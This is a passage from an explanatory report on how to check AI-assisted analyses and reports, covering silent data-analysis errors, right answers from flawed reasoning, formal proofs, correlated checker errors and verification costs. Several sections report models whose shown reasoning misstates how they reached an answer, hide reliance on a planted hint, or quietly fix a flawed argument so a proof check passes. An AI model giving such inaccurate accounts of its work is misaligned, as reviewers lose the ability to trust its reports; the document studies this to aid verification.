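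Errors that cancel out in one calculation can produce a wrong total when somebody reuses the method. The report that counts 1,800 readmissions at £540 each gets the right total, £972,000, for a client with an 18% readmission rate. For a client with the same number of discharges but a 9% rate, the method would still give £972,000, although a 15% reduction in readmissions would save only £486,000.

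### Silent errors in data analysis

Software usually reports an error when a file is missing or a command is invalid, but it can run a badly chosen calculation without reporting one. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with DS-STAR, an AI agent that analyses data and repeatedly checks its own plan. They gave it 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks, 450 of them on financial data. It scored zero on 580 tasks, and on 405 of those (38% of all tasks) it delivered a wrong answer that looked normal, with no warning to the user.

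In one task, a system had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It combined them without specifying how their rows matched, so the software paired every row in one list with every row in the other and produced a neat table of 25 rows. In another, the system merged two tables with an inner join, which keeps only rows that have a match in both. One year had no match and disappeared from the analysis.

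All the systems in the test ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the rate may be lower with stronger models. The task matters too. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) had AI agents set up computer simulations of materials. In the baseline configuration, all five runs of a lithium-ion task contained silent errors. Runs of a copper task with strong models contained two "loud" errors, which would have crashed the simulation, but no silent ones. A crash wastes time, but the agent or the researcher can see it and try again.

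### Right answers from wrong steps

Comparing a final answer with a known result can also miss a reasoning failure. Dutta and Moharir asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write database queries for 100 questions and compared both the results and the queries with reference versions. They tried three prompts.

| Prompt | Correct answers | Correct answers from an invalid query |
|---|---|---|
| Write the query directly | 20 | 11 (55.0%) |
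| Summarize the operations first | 22 | 13 (59.1%) |
| Fill in a structured plan first | 24 | 11 (45.8%) |

About half of the correct answers came from queries that failed the check. A query with a missing filter can return the right result if the filter would not have changed it, then return a wrong one after somebody updates the database. The counts are too small to show that the structured plan helped. Some queries that differed from the reference may also have been reasonable.

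Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, found a similar pattern in written reasoning. Three small open-weight models answered questions in school maths, science and general knowledge. Three larger models then scored each reasoning step as 1 for correct, 0.5 for partly flawed or 0 for wrong, and Advani called the reasoning flawed if the average was below 0.8. By this measure, 50.2% of Mistral-7B's correct answers had flawed reasoning, as did 55.2% of Llama-3-8B's and 69.3% of Qwen-2.5-7B's.

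In Advani's opening example, a model calculates 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and gives the product as 12. The answer is correct only because two mistakes cancel out. The multiplier should be 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16.

The 50–69% range depends heavily on the scoring. A two-step answer with one partly flawed step averages 0.75 and counts as flawed, while a five-step answer with one completely wrong step averages exactly 0.8 and passes. The judges were also language models, and the models they judged are far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. The result shows that a correct answer is poor evidence of correct reasoning in small models, but the percentages don't apply to current large models.

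In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about reasoning models. They mapped how each step in the reasoning of QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B drew on earlier steps, and used another model to mark the wrong steps in maths and science problems. Of the wrong steps, 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach. Another 6.0% contributed to an answer that was still right, and only 14.4% led to a wrong answer.

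The two findings are compatible because Advani measured the share of correct answers that came with flawed reasoning, while Lee and colleagues measured the share of wrong steps that affected an answer. The type of text also matters. A reasoning model's working is full of false starts, which a reviewer can ignore. But a consultant's report normally contains only the steps that are meant to support its conclusion, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that a wrong step there is harmless.

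Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, propose a way to find such failures when nobody knows the right answer. Their example is an item bought for $40 and sold for $55. The model calculates the profit as $10, adds an unexplained "$5 adjustment" and gives the correct answer of $15. The score combines four measures, each between 0 and 1:

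score = 100 × P^a × S^b × C^c × D^d

P measures whether the steps are valid. S measures whether they support the answer, including whether changing a key step changes the answer. C measures whether repeated attempts give the same answer, and D measures whether the attempts that agree also use similar reasoning. The weights a, b, c and d add up to 1.

Multiplying the measures makes one bad result lower the score more than it would in an ordinary average. If the weights are equal and the measures are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, an ordinary average gives 70 out of 100, while this formula gives 52. The design is sensible, but as of July 2026 it was a plan with no experimental results. It covers only mathematics, and the researchers expect it to use 12 to 25 times as much text as simply answering the question.

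### Why displayed reasoning may not be how the model got its answer

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that the reasoning many AI systems show is often not a record of how the model reached its answer, though a reviewer might treat it as one. When researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, they found that it partly used something like a lookup table for adding numbers near 36 and 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

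Models can also work backwards from a suggested answer. In one test, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. Its written derivation ended at 4, but its internal activity showed that it had started from the hint and chosen an intermediate value to fit. In a larger test with hints in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Other researchers have warned that such tests can overstate the problem, and both models date from early 2025.

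The problem also occurs without hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work in which a model may answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" Each answer can come with a reasonable-looking explanation, but at least one answer must be wrong.

Sometimes a model's written reasoning contains an error that the model doesn't use to reach its answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. The final answer is right, but a reader who followed the written steps would get a different one.

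The written steps seem to matter more for some models and tasks than for others. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a small model, Gemma-2-9B, had answered correctly. They altered one step of its reasoning and made the model continue from there. The altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning problems. On easy questions, the model could evidently reach the answer without relying on its written steps.

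*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 larger models. In most of the general-purpose ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the written steps were necessary for the answer. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, 74–88% of the steps were necessary on five of six tasks. But a reasoning mode doesn't guarantee that the written steps matter more. On one task, Grok-4's steps mattered less with its reasoning mode on than with it off.

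Users often see only a summary of a model's reasoning. The thinking text Claude returns is always a summary, according to Anthropic's developer documentation. In ChatGPT, a separate model writes the summary and blocks harmful content, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

A reviewer can still check an argument in a document. If the premises are true and each step follows, the conclusion is sound however the model arrived at it. But the reviewer can't use the displayed reasoning as evidence of what the model did. Dutta and Moharir point out that an explanation may state that the system excluded trial accounts when the query it ran included them, so the reviewer has to read the query.

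The reviewer should also look at the prompt if it is available. If the consultant told the model that the client hoped to save about £5 million, the model may have built a calculation to reach that figure, and its explanation probably won't mention the hint.

### Recomputation

To recompute a result, the reviewer should first write the calculation in words, with a unit for every quantity, before looking at the document's formula:

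readmissions avoided per year = discharges per year × (old readmissions per discharge − new readmissions per discharge)

The units on the right reduce to readmissions per year, as they should. In the passage's version, 15% is a share of readmissions, so multiplying it by discharges doesn't give the number of readmissions. Someone who only checks 12,000 × 0.15 on a calculator will get 1,800 and miss the error.

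With a large dataset, the reviewer also needs to know which rows went into the calculation. Dutta and Moharir recommend that the system record a short "execution contract" that lists the group of people or items, the period, the filters, the fields used to match tables, and the numerator and denominator of any ratio. Another person can then run the same query on the same version of the data. For the hospital estimate, the contract would show whether the denominator was discharges or readmissions.

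Checking row counts and totals helps find data that the analysis has dropped or duplicated. If the client has 12,000 discharges, the merged table should contain 12,000 unless the analyst can explain the difference. Counting the distinct hospitals, months or years before and after each merge would have revealed the missing year in Yan and colleagues' example, and a row count would have revealed the table of 25 pairs.

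Yan and colleagues built some of these checks into a system called RADAR, which can reject an operation before it runs. If an agent filters a column for "United States" but RADAR's complete list of the column's values contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects the filter and shows the agent the list. If RADAR has only a partial list, it allows the filter because the value might appear in the rest of the column.

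RADAR reduced silent errors from 405 with DS-STAR to 289. Errors in transforming data, such as bad merges, fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of the results delivered, but errors in choosing data fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. Software can detect that a filter matches nothing, but it can't easily detect that the analyst should have used the fiscal quarter.

Recalculating a document's figures finds arithmetic errors, percentages calculated from the wrong base, and wrong units. It also finds lost data if the reviewer starts from the original files. It doesn't show whether the inputs are true or whether the document is right about what caused a change in the figures. A reviewer who uses the document's own method can also repeat its mistakes.

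### Working back from the conclusion

The plausibility test on the hospital passage worked backwards from the answer to what would have to be true. A reviewer can do the same with almost any important number by comparing it with a total that it can't exceed. At £3,000 each, the client's 2,160 readmissions cost £6.48 million, so saving £5.4 million would mean eliminating 83% of that cost.

This takes very little time and works well on large errors, but it won't find a wrong answer of plausible size. If the report's estimate had been £1.2 million, for instance, it would have passed despite being 23% too high.

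To check a conclusion about causes, the reviewer supposes that the stated cause had no effect and asks what else could have produced the result. Readmissions might have fallen nationwide that year, or the hospitals might have admitted fewer seriously ill patients. In the fictional study by Lind and Okafor, two of the nine hospitals also opened community clinics. The reviewer then looks for evidence that would distinguish between the explanations, such as results from the seven hospitals without new clinics. If readmissions fell just as much there, the clinics are an unlikely explanation, but a nationwide fall could still explain the result.

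Working backwards is less useful when a model does it already knowing the answer. A model asked to "show why the saving is £5.4 million" may fit its steps to that figure, like the model given the trigonometry hint. It is better to ask what evidence would make the estimate wrong.

### Changing an input

A reviewer can spot a faulty calculation without knowing the correct answer by changing an input and checking whether the result changes sensibly. If the reviewer sets the client's readmission rate to zero, the saving should also be zero, because there would be no readmissions to prevent. The passage's formula still gives £5.4 million because it doesn't include the client's readmission rate.

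| Change | What the saving should do | What the passage's formula does |
|---|---|---|
| Double the discharges | Double | Doubles |
| Set the cost of a readmission to zero | Fall to zero | Falls to zero |
| Set the client's readmission rate to zero | Fall to zero | Stays at £5.4 million |
| Add a programme cost of £1 million | Fall by £1 million | Stays at £5.4 million |

The first two changes reveal nothing, so a reviewer should vary every quantity that ought to affect the result, including those missing from the formula. The last row also shows how much the omitted premise affects the result. With the corrected figure of £972,000, a programme costing £1 million a year would lose money.

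The same method can test a model's judgement. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys many cases in which a model seems to do well but gives a different answer after a trivial change, such as reordering the options or rephrasing the question. If a model recommends the first of three suppliers, the reviewer can reorder the list and ask again in a new chat. If the recommendation changes, the order may have influenced it.

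A stable answer is weaker evidence, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Changing the inputs also doesn't reveal a false value, because the estimate would change correctly with any cost per readmission, including an invented one.

### A second analysis done blind

Someone who has seen the draft's answer may follow its method without noticing. In a blind analysis, the second analyst receives the question and the original data, but not the draft's reasoning or result. The analysts then compare their definitions and intermediate figures before comparing final answers. If one analyst calculated 324 avoided readmissions and the other 1,800, they can trace the difference to the number each multiplied by 15%.

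The question has to be precise enough for two analysts to answer it the same way. "How much would early-discharge planning save?" doesn't specify whether to include the cost of the programme or whether to use average or marginal costs. If the analysts choose differently, they can disagree without either having made a mistake, though their disagreement does show the client how much the estimate depends on those choices.

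A language model can do the second analysis, preferably one from a different developer. Shukla and colleagues' plan requires the checking model to belong to a different family than the model it checks, because related models may share mistakes. A different prompt or a larger version of the same model doesn't count as independent. They also have the checking model solve the problem without seeing the original reasoning or answer.

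Hiding the correct answer from a checker probably makes it little worse at finding wrong steps. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, asked four models to find wrong steps in reasoning, with and without the correct answer in the prompt. In 11 of 12 comparisons, including the answer made no significant difference. Overall, the models identified the first wrong step 58–67% of the time. Without the answer, they identified it in 71–77% of problems with logically invalid steps, but in 48–59% of problems in a category that included missing conditions.

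Asking a model to criticize its own work is a poor substitute for a second analysis, at least with small models. In Advani's tests, asking models to criticize or verify their reasoning made it worse in 78% of conditions, though the average effect was small. Advani suggests that the models were writing text that looked like reflection without finding their mistakes. Larger reasoning models do better. Lee and colleagues found that when these models explicitly corrected a step as they worked, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%.

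A blind analysis is the best of these procedures for finding a wrong method, because the second analyst has to choose a method independently. It can't reveal a mistake that both analysts make, or help if both use the same faulty data. Ling and colleagues' method for improving reasoning has a similar weakness, because it keeps the steps that recur across five attempts by a model. A misconception that appears in most of the attempts will probably survive.

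### Running code on known cases

If the estimate comes from a spreadsheet or a program, the reviewer can run it on a small example with a known answer. The example could have 1,000 discharges, with 180 readmissions before the programme and 153 after, and a cost of £100 per readmission. The result should be 27 avoided readmissions and a saving of £2,700. A spreadsheet or program that repeats the passage's mistake would return 150 and £15,000.

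The reviewer should work out the expected answers by hand before running the program. If the model that wrote the program also writes the tests, it may put the same mistake into both.

The test data should include the awkward features of real records, such as a month with no data, a hospital whose name appears in two spellings, and a patient readmitted twice. A program is most likely to drop, duplicate or fill in data without warning when it processes records like these. For a blank month, the reviewer has to decide in advance whether the program should stop, leave the month out and report it, or estimate a value and label it as an estimate.

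Test cases with known answers reveal programming errors, and the reviewer can rerun them whenever the program changes. But they cover only the situations the reviewer thought of. They also test the program against the reviewer's understanding of the task, so they will miss an error if the reviewer has misunderstood what the client wants.

### What a formal proof certifies

The strictest check available is a formal proof, in which someone writes a claim and its proof in a language such as Lean, and software confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and earlier results. If Lean accepts a complete proof, the theorem as written in Lean is true, and readers don't need to trust the person or model that wrote the proof. But Lean can't check whether the theorem matches what its author meant, or whether the proof matches an argument written in ordinary language.

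Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how a false argument can seem to pass a formal check. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, although the original expression equals 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this corrected proof, although the submitted argument was still wrong.

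Bastounis and colleagues found smaller mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up. The Lean version proves the theorem. But one lemma in the written paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five and so proves a weaker bound. They argue that mathematicians still have to review the written argument because the Lean proof doesn't confirm every statement in the paper. They don't claim that the paper's lemma is wrong.

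Software that translates proofs into Lean may correct the mistakes that a checker needs to find. *LeanSide* (2026) tested a system that translates students' proofs one step at a time. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and the system corrected it because Lean would otherwise have rejected the statement.

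The theorem itself can also change when it is translated into a formal language. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." A Lean version has to state that the set isn't empty, because a function on an empty set has no maximum. Readers take that condition for granted, but a formal version without it is a different, false claim. In a pilot study, 19% of the translations changed the meaning.

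*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems translate 227 university-level statements into Lean, a formal proof language, without proving them. An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced valid Lean code for 87.2% of the statements, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful to the original. Human reviewers confirmed most of the rejections as real errors. Newer models do much better. A review of 54 rejected translations produced by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 found only four translation errors, and most of the other rejections were the judges' mistakes.

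Even with better translation, a report that a file compiled successfully doesn't show that the original claim was proved. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) points out that Lean will compile an empty file without errors, or a file that defines a mathematical property as "True" or leaves out half of the theorem. A person who understands the original claim should therefore read the formal statement, including every definition and condition, before relying on the proof.

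Formal proof suits mathematics and some software, where people can state the premises exactly. Most professional conclusions depend partly on premises that no proof can establish, such as the claim that early-discharge planning caused the fall in readmissions. Even the arithmetic in the hospital passage could pass, because Lean would correctly confirm a saving of £5.4 million if the consultant defined the saving as 15% of discharges multiplied by £3,000.

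## Deciding how much to check and who or what should do it

A reviewer probably won't have time to apply all of these checks to every sentence of a forty-page report before the client needs it. Suppose the report containing the hospital passage has 60 factual claims, 40 references and 20 reasoning steps leading to its recommendation. The reviewer has to decide which of these to check, and whether a colleague or an AI model should share the work.

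### What a random sample can show

Checking a random sample is an obvious way to save time. But if 3 of the 60 claims are false and the reviewer checks 10, the chance of missing all three is

(50/60) × (49/59) × (48/58) ≈ 57%

The reviewer would have to check 38 claims for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three, and 59 for a 95% chance of finding them all.

A sample with no errors is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a share p of the claims is false, the chance that n randomly chosen claims are all true is about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p of roughly 3/n. If 10 sampled claims are all true, the bound is about 30%, and lowering it to 1% takes an error-free sample of 300. This rule slightly overstates the bound for a short document. In a report with 60 claims, an error-free sample of 10 gives a 95% upper bound of 14 false claims, or 23%.

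The rule assumes that the sample is random, so it doesn't apply if only the first ten claims in a report are checked. It also assumes that the check finds every error in the sample. If the check finds only 80% of them, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(0.8n), or from 10% to 12.5% for 30 claims.

### How much of each kind to check

The reviewer should look up all 40 references, because each takes only minutes and a sample could easily miss an invented one.

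When checking support and facts, the reviewer should use the ranking by consequence to decide how thoroughly to check each claim. If the recommendation rests on 15 of the 60 claims, the reviewer checks all 15 against their sources or records and samples the other 45. Even if a sample of 15 from those 45 contains no errors, as many as six of the 45 could be false, so the sampled group should include only claims where the client could tolerate an error. If even one claim in the sample is false, the reviewer has good reason to check the rest of the 45.

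*Selective Verification in Centralized Admissions* (2026) proves a similar result for school admissions, where applicants claim priority on grounds such as living nearby. Checking a claim only when it could decide who gets a place produces the same assignments as checking every claim. In simulations, checking claims only once an application reached a school eliminated 62.6% of the checks, and skipping claims that could not affect the school's choice eliminated more than a third of the rest.

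But checking only the successful applicants can miss a false claim that caused someone else to be rejected. Similarly, a reviewer who checks only a consulting report's evidence for early-discharge planning might miss a false claim that led the consultant to reject a better programme.

A chain of reasoning can't be sampled in this way, because one bad step can sink the conclusion. If the recommendation needs 20 steps, each 98% reliable, and they fail independently, the chance that all of them are sound is

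0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

Checking five of an argument's 20 steps and finding them sound raises the probability that all 20 are sound to only 74%. If one of the 20 steps is wrong, a random sample of five misses it 75% of the time. The reviewer should therefore check every step the recommendation depends on.

Independence here means that a failure in one step doesn't change the chance of a failure in another. The chain would be sound 98% of the time if every failure came from a misunderstanding that spoiled all 20 steps, and 60% of the time if no two steps ever failed together.

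### Why two checkers may be little better than one

Independence matters even more when a firm adds a second checker. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss the same errors, together they still miss 20%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for cases in between:

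both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of errors that the first and second checkers miss, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. For two checkers that each miss 20%, the formula reduces to 4% + 16% × ρ.

| Correlation between misses (ρ) | Errors that both miss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4 |
| 0.26 | 8 |
| 0.36 | 10 |
| 1 (identical) | 20 |

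The two middle values come from experiments on 15 open-weight models. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read, from each model's internal activity, whether it judged a claim to be true. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family (related models from one developer) and 0.26 for models from different families.

This difference had little effect on how many errors got through. In pairs from the same family, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% in pairs from different families. With a second type of classifier, the rates were 8.4% and 8.9%, so the mixed pairs did slightly worse. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. On average, the second model disagreed with only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors, so the other 60% would have passed both checks.

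Under the formula, a second checker's accuracy can matter more than how much it differs from the first. Suppose a firm has a checker that misses 20% of errors. Adding another that misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.26 between their misses, leaves 8.2% of errors undetected. Adding one that misses only 10% leaves 6.3% undetected, even if the correlation is 0.36. A firm should therefore test possible checkers on documents with known errors before choosing one because it comes from a different company.

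Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The reviewer gives both models a claim and its opposite in separate questions, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The test misses the error when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

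### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Gorbett and colleagues had the models answer without reasoning first, and some of the models were small, but models also share many errors in other tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

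*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement, with models that answered wrongly choosing the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the right answer was often outvoted.

A panel of models does no better on a task that resembles a support check. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth depends on the number of judges, k, and the average correlation between their errors, r:

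independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli estimates that panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across three sets of questions, about twice as many as the models. The estimate uses answers drawn at random from a large pool of people, so it may be too high for colleagues who trained together and work from the same template.

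Comparing models in pairs can also underestimate how often every model in a panel is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems (5.2%), so a vote among them couldn't have chosen the right answer. The correlations between pairs predicted only about 2%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3.0% to 8.1%.

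Adding checkers can't remove errors that none of them can detect. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) expresses this limit as a minimum error rate. If 5% of claims are false and 30% of those are of a kind that no checker can detect, at least 1.5% of all claims will remain false however many checkers the firm adds.

### What a different model, source or person adds

A model is usually a poor choice for checking its own draft. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models corrected an error much less often when it was placed in their own answer than when the same error was presented as someone else's work. The "blind-spot rate", which measures this gap, averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026). Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the rate by 89.3%, so the models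 could often recognize the mistake when prompted to look for it. A reviewer with access to only one model should at least paste the draft into a new chat and present it as someone else's work.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a study of 37 models, found that checking by a model from another family improved results most and self-checking improved them least. The models checked solutions to problems in maths, logic, science and general knowledge. Stronger models gained less from checking themselves but were better at checking other families' work. The gains were largest in maths and logic, so a second model may be more useful for checking a savings calculation than for confirming an obscure fact from memory.

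Lu and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Gorbett and colleagues' finding that model family made little difference, probably because the tasks differed. Lu and colleagues' checker judged a solution that a model had written, and models tend to accept reasoning that resembles their own. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, neither model had written the claims. Using a checker from a different family may therefore reduce the bias towards similar reasoning without supplying facts that both models lack.

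Researchers disagree about how strongly models favour their own writing when they score it. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found some self-preference in every model it tested, all of which process both images and text. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that two judge models favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, while a third marked its own family down by 2.8 points. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong pattern of self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that simple comparisons can confuse bias with quality, because a model may score its family's answers higher when they are better. The bias is a reason to use a different model for checking if one is available, but it probably doesn't justify expecting a large improvement.

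What the reviewer tells the checker can matter more. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) added misleading cues to factual questions, such as a suggestion that most people preferred a particular answer. Accuracy ranged from 97.0% for one model with distracting text to 50.5% for another with a false appeal to authority. A second model from the same family corrected only some of the resulting errors. The reviewer should give the checker the claim and the source without mentioning who wrote the draft or what the partner thinks of it.

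A firm can also use disagreement between models to decide which answers a person should read. In Demir's test with missing holdings, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong holding for 18.4% of the questions. Accepting its answer only when a second model agreed cut this to 9.4%. But the share of questions sent to a person even though the right holding was among the options rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. For every 1,000 questions, the second model prevented 90 wrong citations and added 97 unnecessary reviews. Using it is worthwhile if a wrong citation costs the firm more than about 1.1 times as much as an unnecessary review, which is almost certainly true of a court filing.

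Checking a figure against another source can reveal errors that checking it with another model can't. If two models have learned the same false cost of £3,000 per readmission, both will accept it, but the client's accounts can show that it is wrong.

A person can phone the client's finance department, use a paid database and notice that the report never mentions the cost of the programme. People also make different mistakes from models, if Kohli's estimate is right. But this advantage shrinks when the person sees the model's results first, as the radiologists who were given wrong AI suggestions did. So the person should record a judgement on the most important claims before opening the model's results.

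### Time, money and access

Running the models costs very little. In Demir's test, 1,000 questions cost about 66 cents with Gemini 3.8 Flash and about one cent with the second model. The main expense is the staff time needed to follow up the flags. If each takes ten minutes, the 127 unnecessary reviews per 1,000 questions would take a person about 21 hours.

Agents that find the sources themselves need more computing power. The GPT-5 agent that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested took 15.3 steps per excerpt on average, or roughly four per citation. At that rate, a brief with 1,000 citations would need more than 4,000 steps.

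Access to case law can cost more than the computing used to check citations. PACER, the US federal courts' system, charges by the page, and commercial legal databases routinely bill up to $100 per query. Large law firms can afford these fees, but people without a lawyer often can't. Checking whether a case exists may require a subscription in the United States, whereas an Ontario tribunal described the same check as "a simple search on CanLII", a free database of judgments from all Canadian courts.

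Lawyers have told courts that they lacked the time to check AI-generated citations. When they skip the check, opposing lawyers, court clerks and judges have to do it instead, searching for cases that may not exist.

### Whether checking cancels the time that AI saves

*The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that the more efficient AI makes legal work, the more lawyers have to check by hand, so the net value of AI is often negligible. If this is right, a firm that checks properly has little reason to use AI for drafting. A report discussed on a Lawfare podcast lists the need for human oversight among three obstacles to cheaper legal services.

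Yuvaraj presents the verification-value paradox as a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that the argument lacks fresh, robust evidence. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) accepts the paradox for core legal work but says that checking is a light burden for low-stakes tasks.

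The paradox is most convincing for documents that depend on reading sources. A consultant who writes a literature review by hand has read the sources by the end, and so has already done much of the support check. If a model writes the draft, someone still has to read the sources to check it fully, so the firm saves time on drafting but not on research.

*Managing Verification Debt* (2026) says that the time needed to check a document depends on how new the work is, what evidence is available, how much the checker knows and what could go wrong. The document's length is a poor guide to how long checking will take. Checking a correct draft can take as long as checking one with errors.

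The table shows the estimated time to check the 60-claim report, using invented times for each check. The selective plan covers the 15 claims that support the recommendation and a sample of 15 others.

| Work | Full checking | Selective checking |
|---|---|---|
| 40 references at 2 minutes each | 1.3 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 60 or 30 claims at 15 minutes each | 15 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 20 reasoning steps at 10 minutes each | 3.3 hours | 3.3 hours |
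| Total | 19.7 hours | 12.2 hours |

If AI saved 15 hours of writing and research, full checking would cancel the saving, and selective checking would leave about three hours of it. At five minutes per claim, full checking would take 9.7 hours. A fair comparison would also subtract from the checking time the hours the firm already spends reviewing reports written by people.

Existing measurements cover only parts of this work. Taranukhin and Shwartz's estimate of 30 to 60 minutes for a difficult legal question supports the paradox. The results for the tool for reviewing debt cases are evidence against it, since the tool reduced both errors and the time per requirement. That tool directed people to evidence in a case file, which suggests that AI may save more time by finding the passage to check than by writing the draft. A firm can test the paradox on its own work by recording how long people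 spend on each check and comparing the total with the time similar documents take without AI.

### Litigation document review as a model

Evidence about a tool's reliability could justify less checking. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) allows lawyers to verify less when earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". But *From Process to Evidence* argues that almost no such evidence exists for legal AI, so institutions rely on policies and training. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), a law firm's written policy required independent verification but didn't specify how much checking the tool and task required. One of the firm's lawyers still filed documents containing hallucinations.

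The exception is document review in litigation, where each side has to find and hand over the documents relevant to the case. Lawyers have used software to sort these documents for over a decade, and courts accept it because lawyers can measure how well it works.

Suppose the software sorts 100,000 documents, selecting 20,000 as relevant and rejecting 80,000. Lawyers read a random sample from each group and find that 80% of the selected documents and 2% of the rejected ones are relevant. The software has therefore found about 16,000 relevant documents and missed about 1,600, so its recall is

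16,000 / (16,000 + 1,600) ≈ 91%

If the sample of rejected documents contained 1,500 items, the estimated range for recall would be about 88% to 94%, accounting only for sampling error in that group. The two sides can then argue about whether that is high enough.

*From Process to Evidence* gives three reasons this works. The software sorts a fixed set of documents, people can establish the right answer for a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate. An AI-written brief has none of these advantages. Each brief is unique, checking some parts takes as much work as writing them, and a single invented case matters more than missing 5% of relevant documents.

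These statistical methods can be applied to the individual claims in a generated document, but not to omissions or to the argument as a whole. The paper therefore goes too far in concluding that they don't apply to generated documents. Once a reviewer has listed the 60 claims in a report, they form a fixed set, and checking a random sample gives an estimate of how many are false. That estimate applies only to the listed claims in that report.

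A firm that produces many similar documents can measure how often its process makes major errors. For example, a clinic could compare 300 randomly chosen AI-written notes with recordings of the consultations. If it found no major errors, it could be 95% confident that at most about 1% of its notes contain one. This would help the clinic decide how many future notes to check in full, although any particular note could still be wrong. The clinic would need to repeat the test after changing the model or using it for a different type of consultation.

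Where no such measurement exists and full checking costs too much, *From Process to Evidence* lists other options for a lawyer: decline the task, do it without AI, use AI only for the parts that are easy to verify, or check what is possible and accept the remaining risk. For the hospital report, the consultant could calculate the savings from the client's records without AI and have the model draft only the description of early-discharge planning.

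## Correcting errors, keeping records and assigning responsibility

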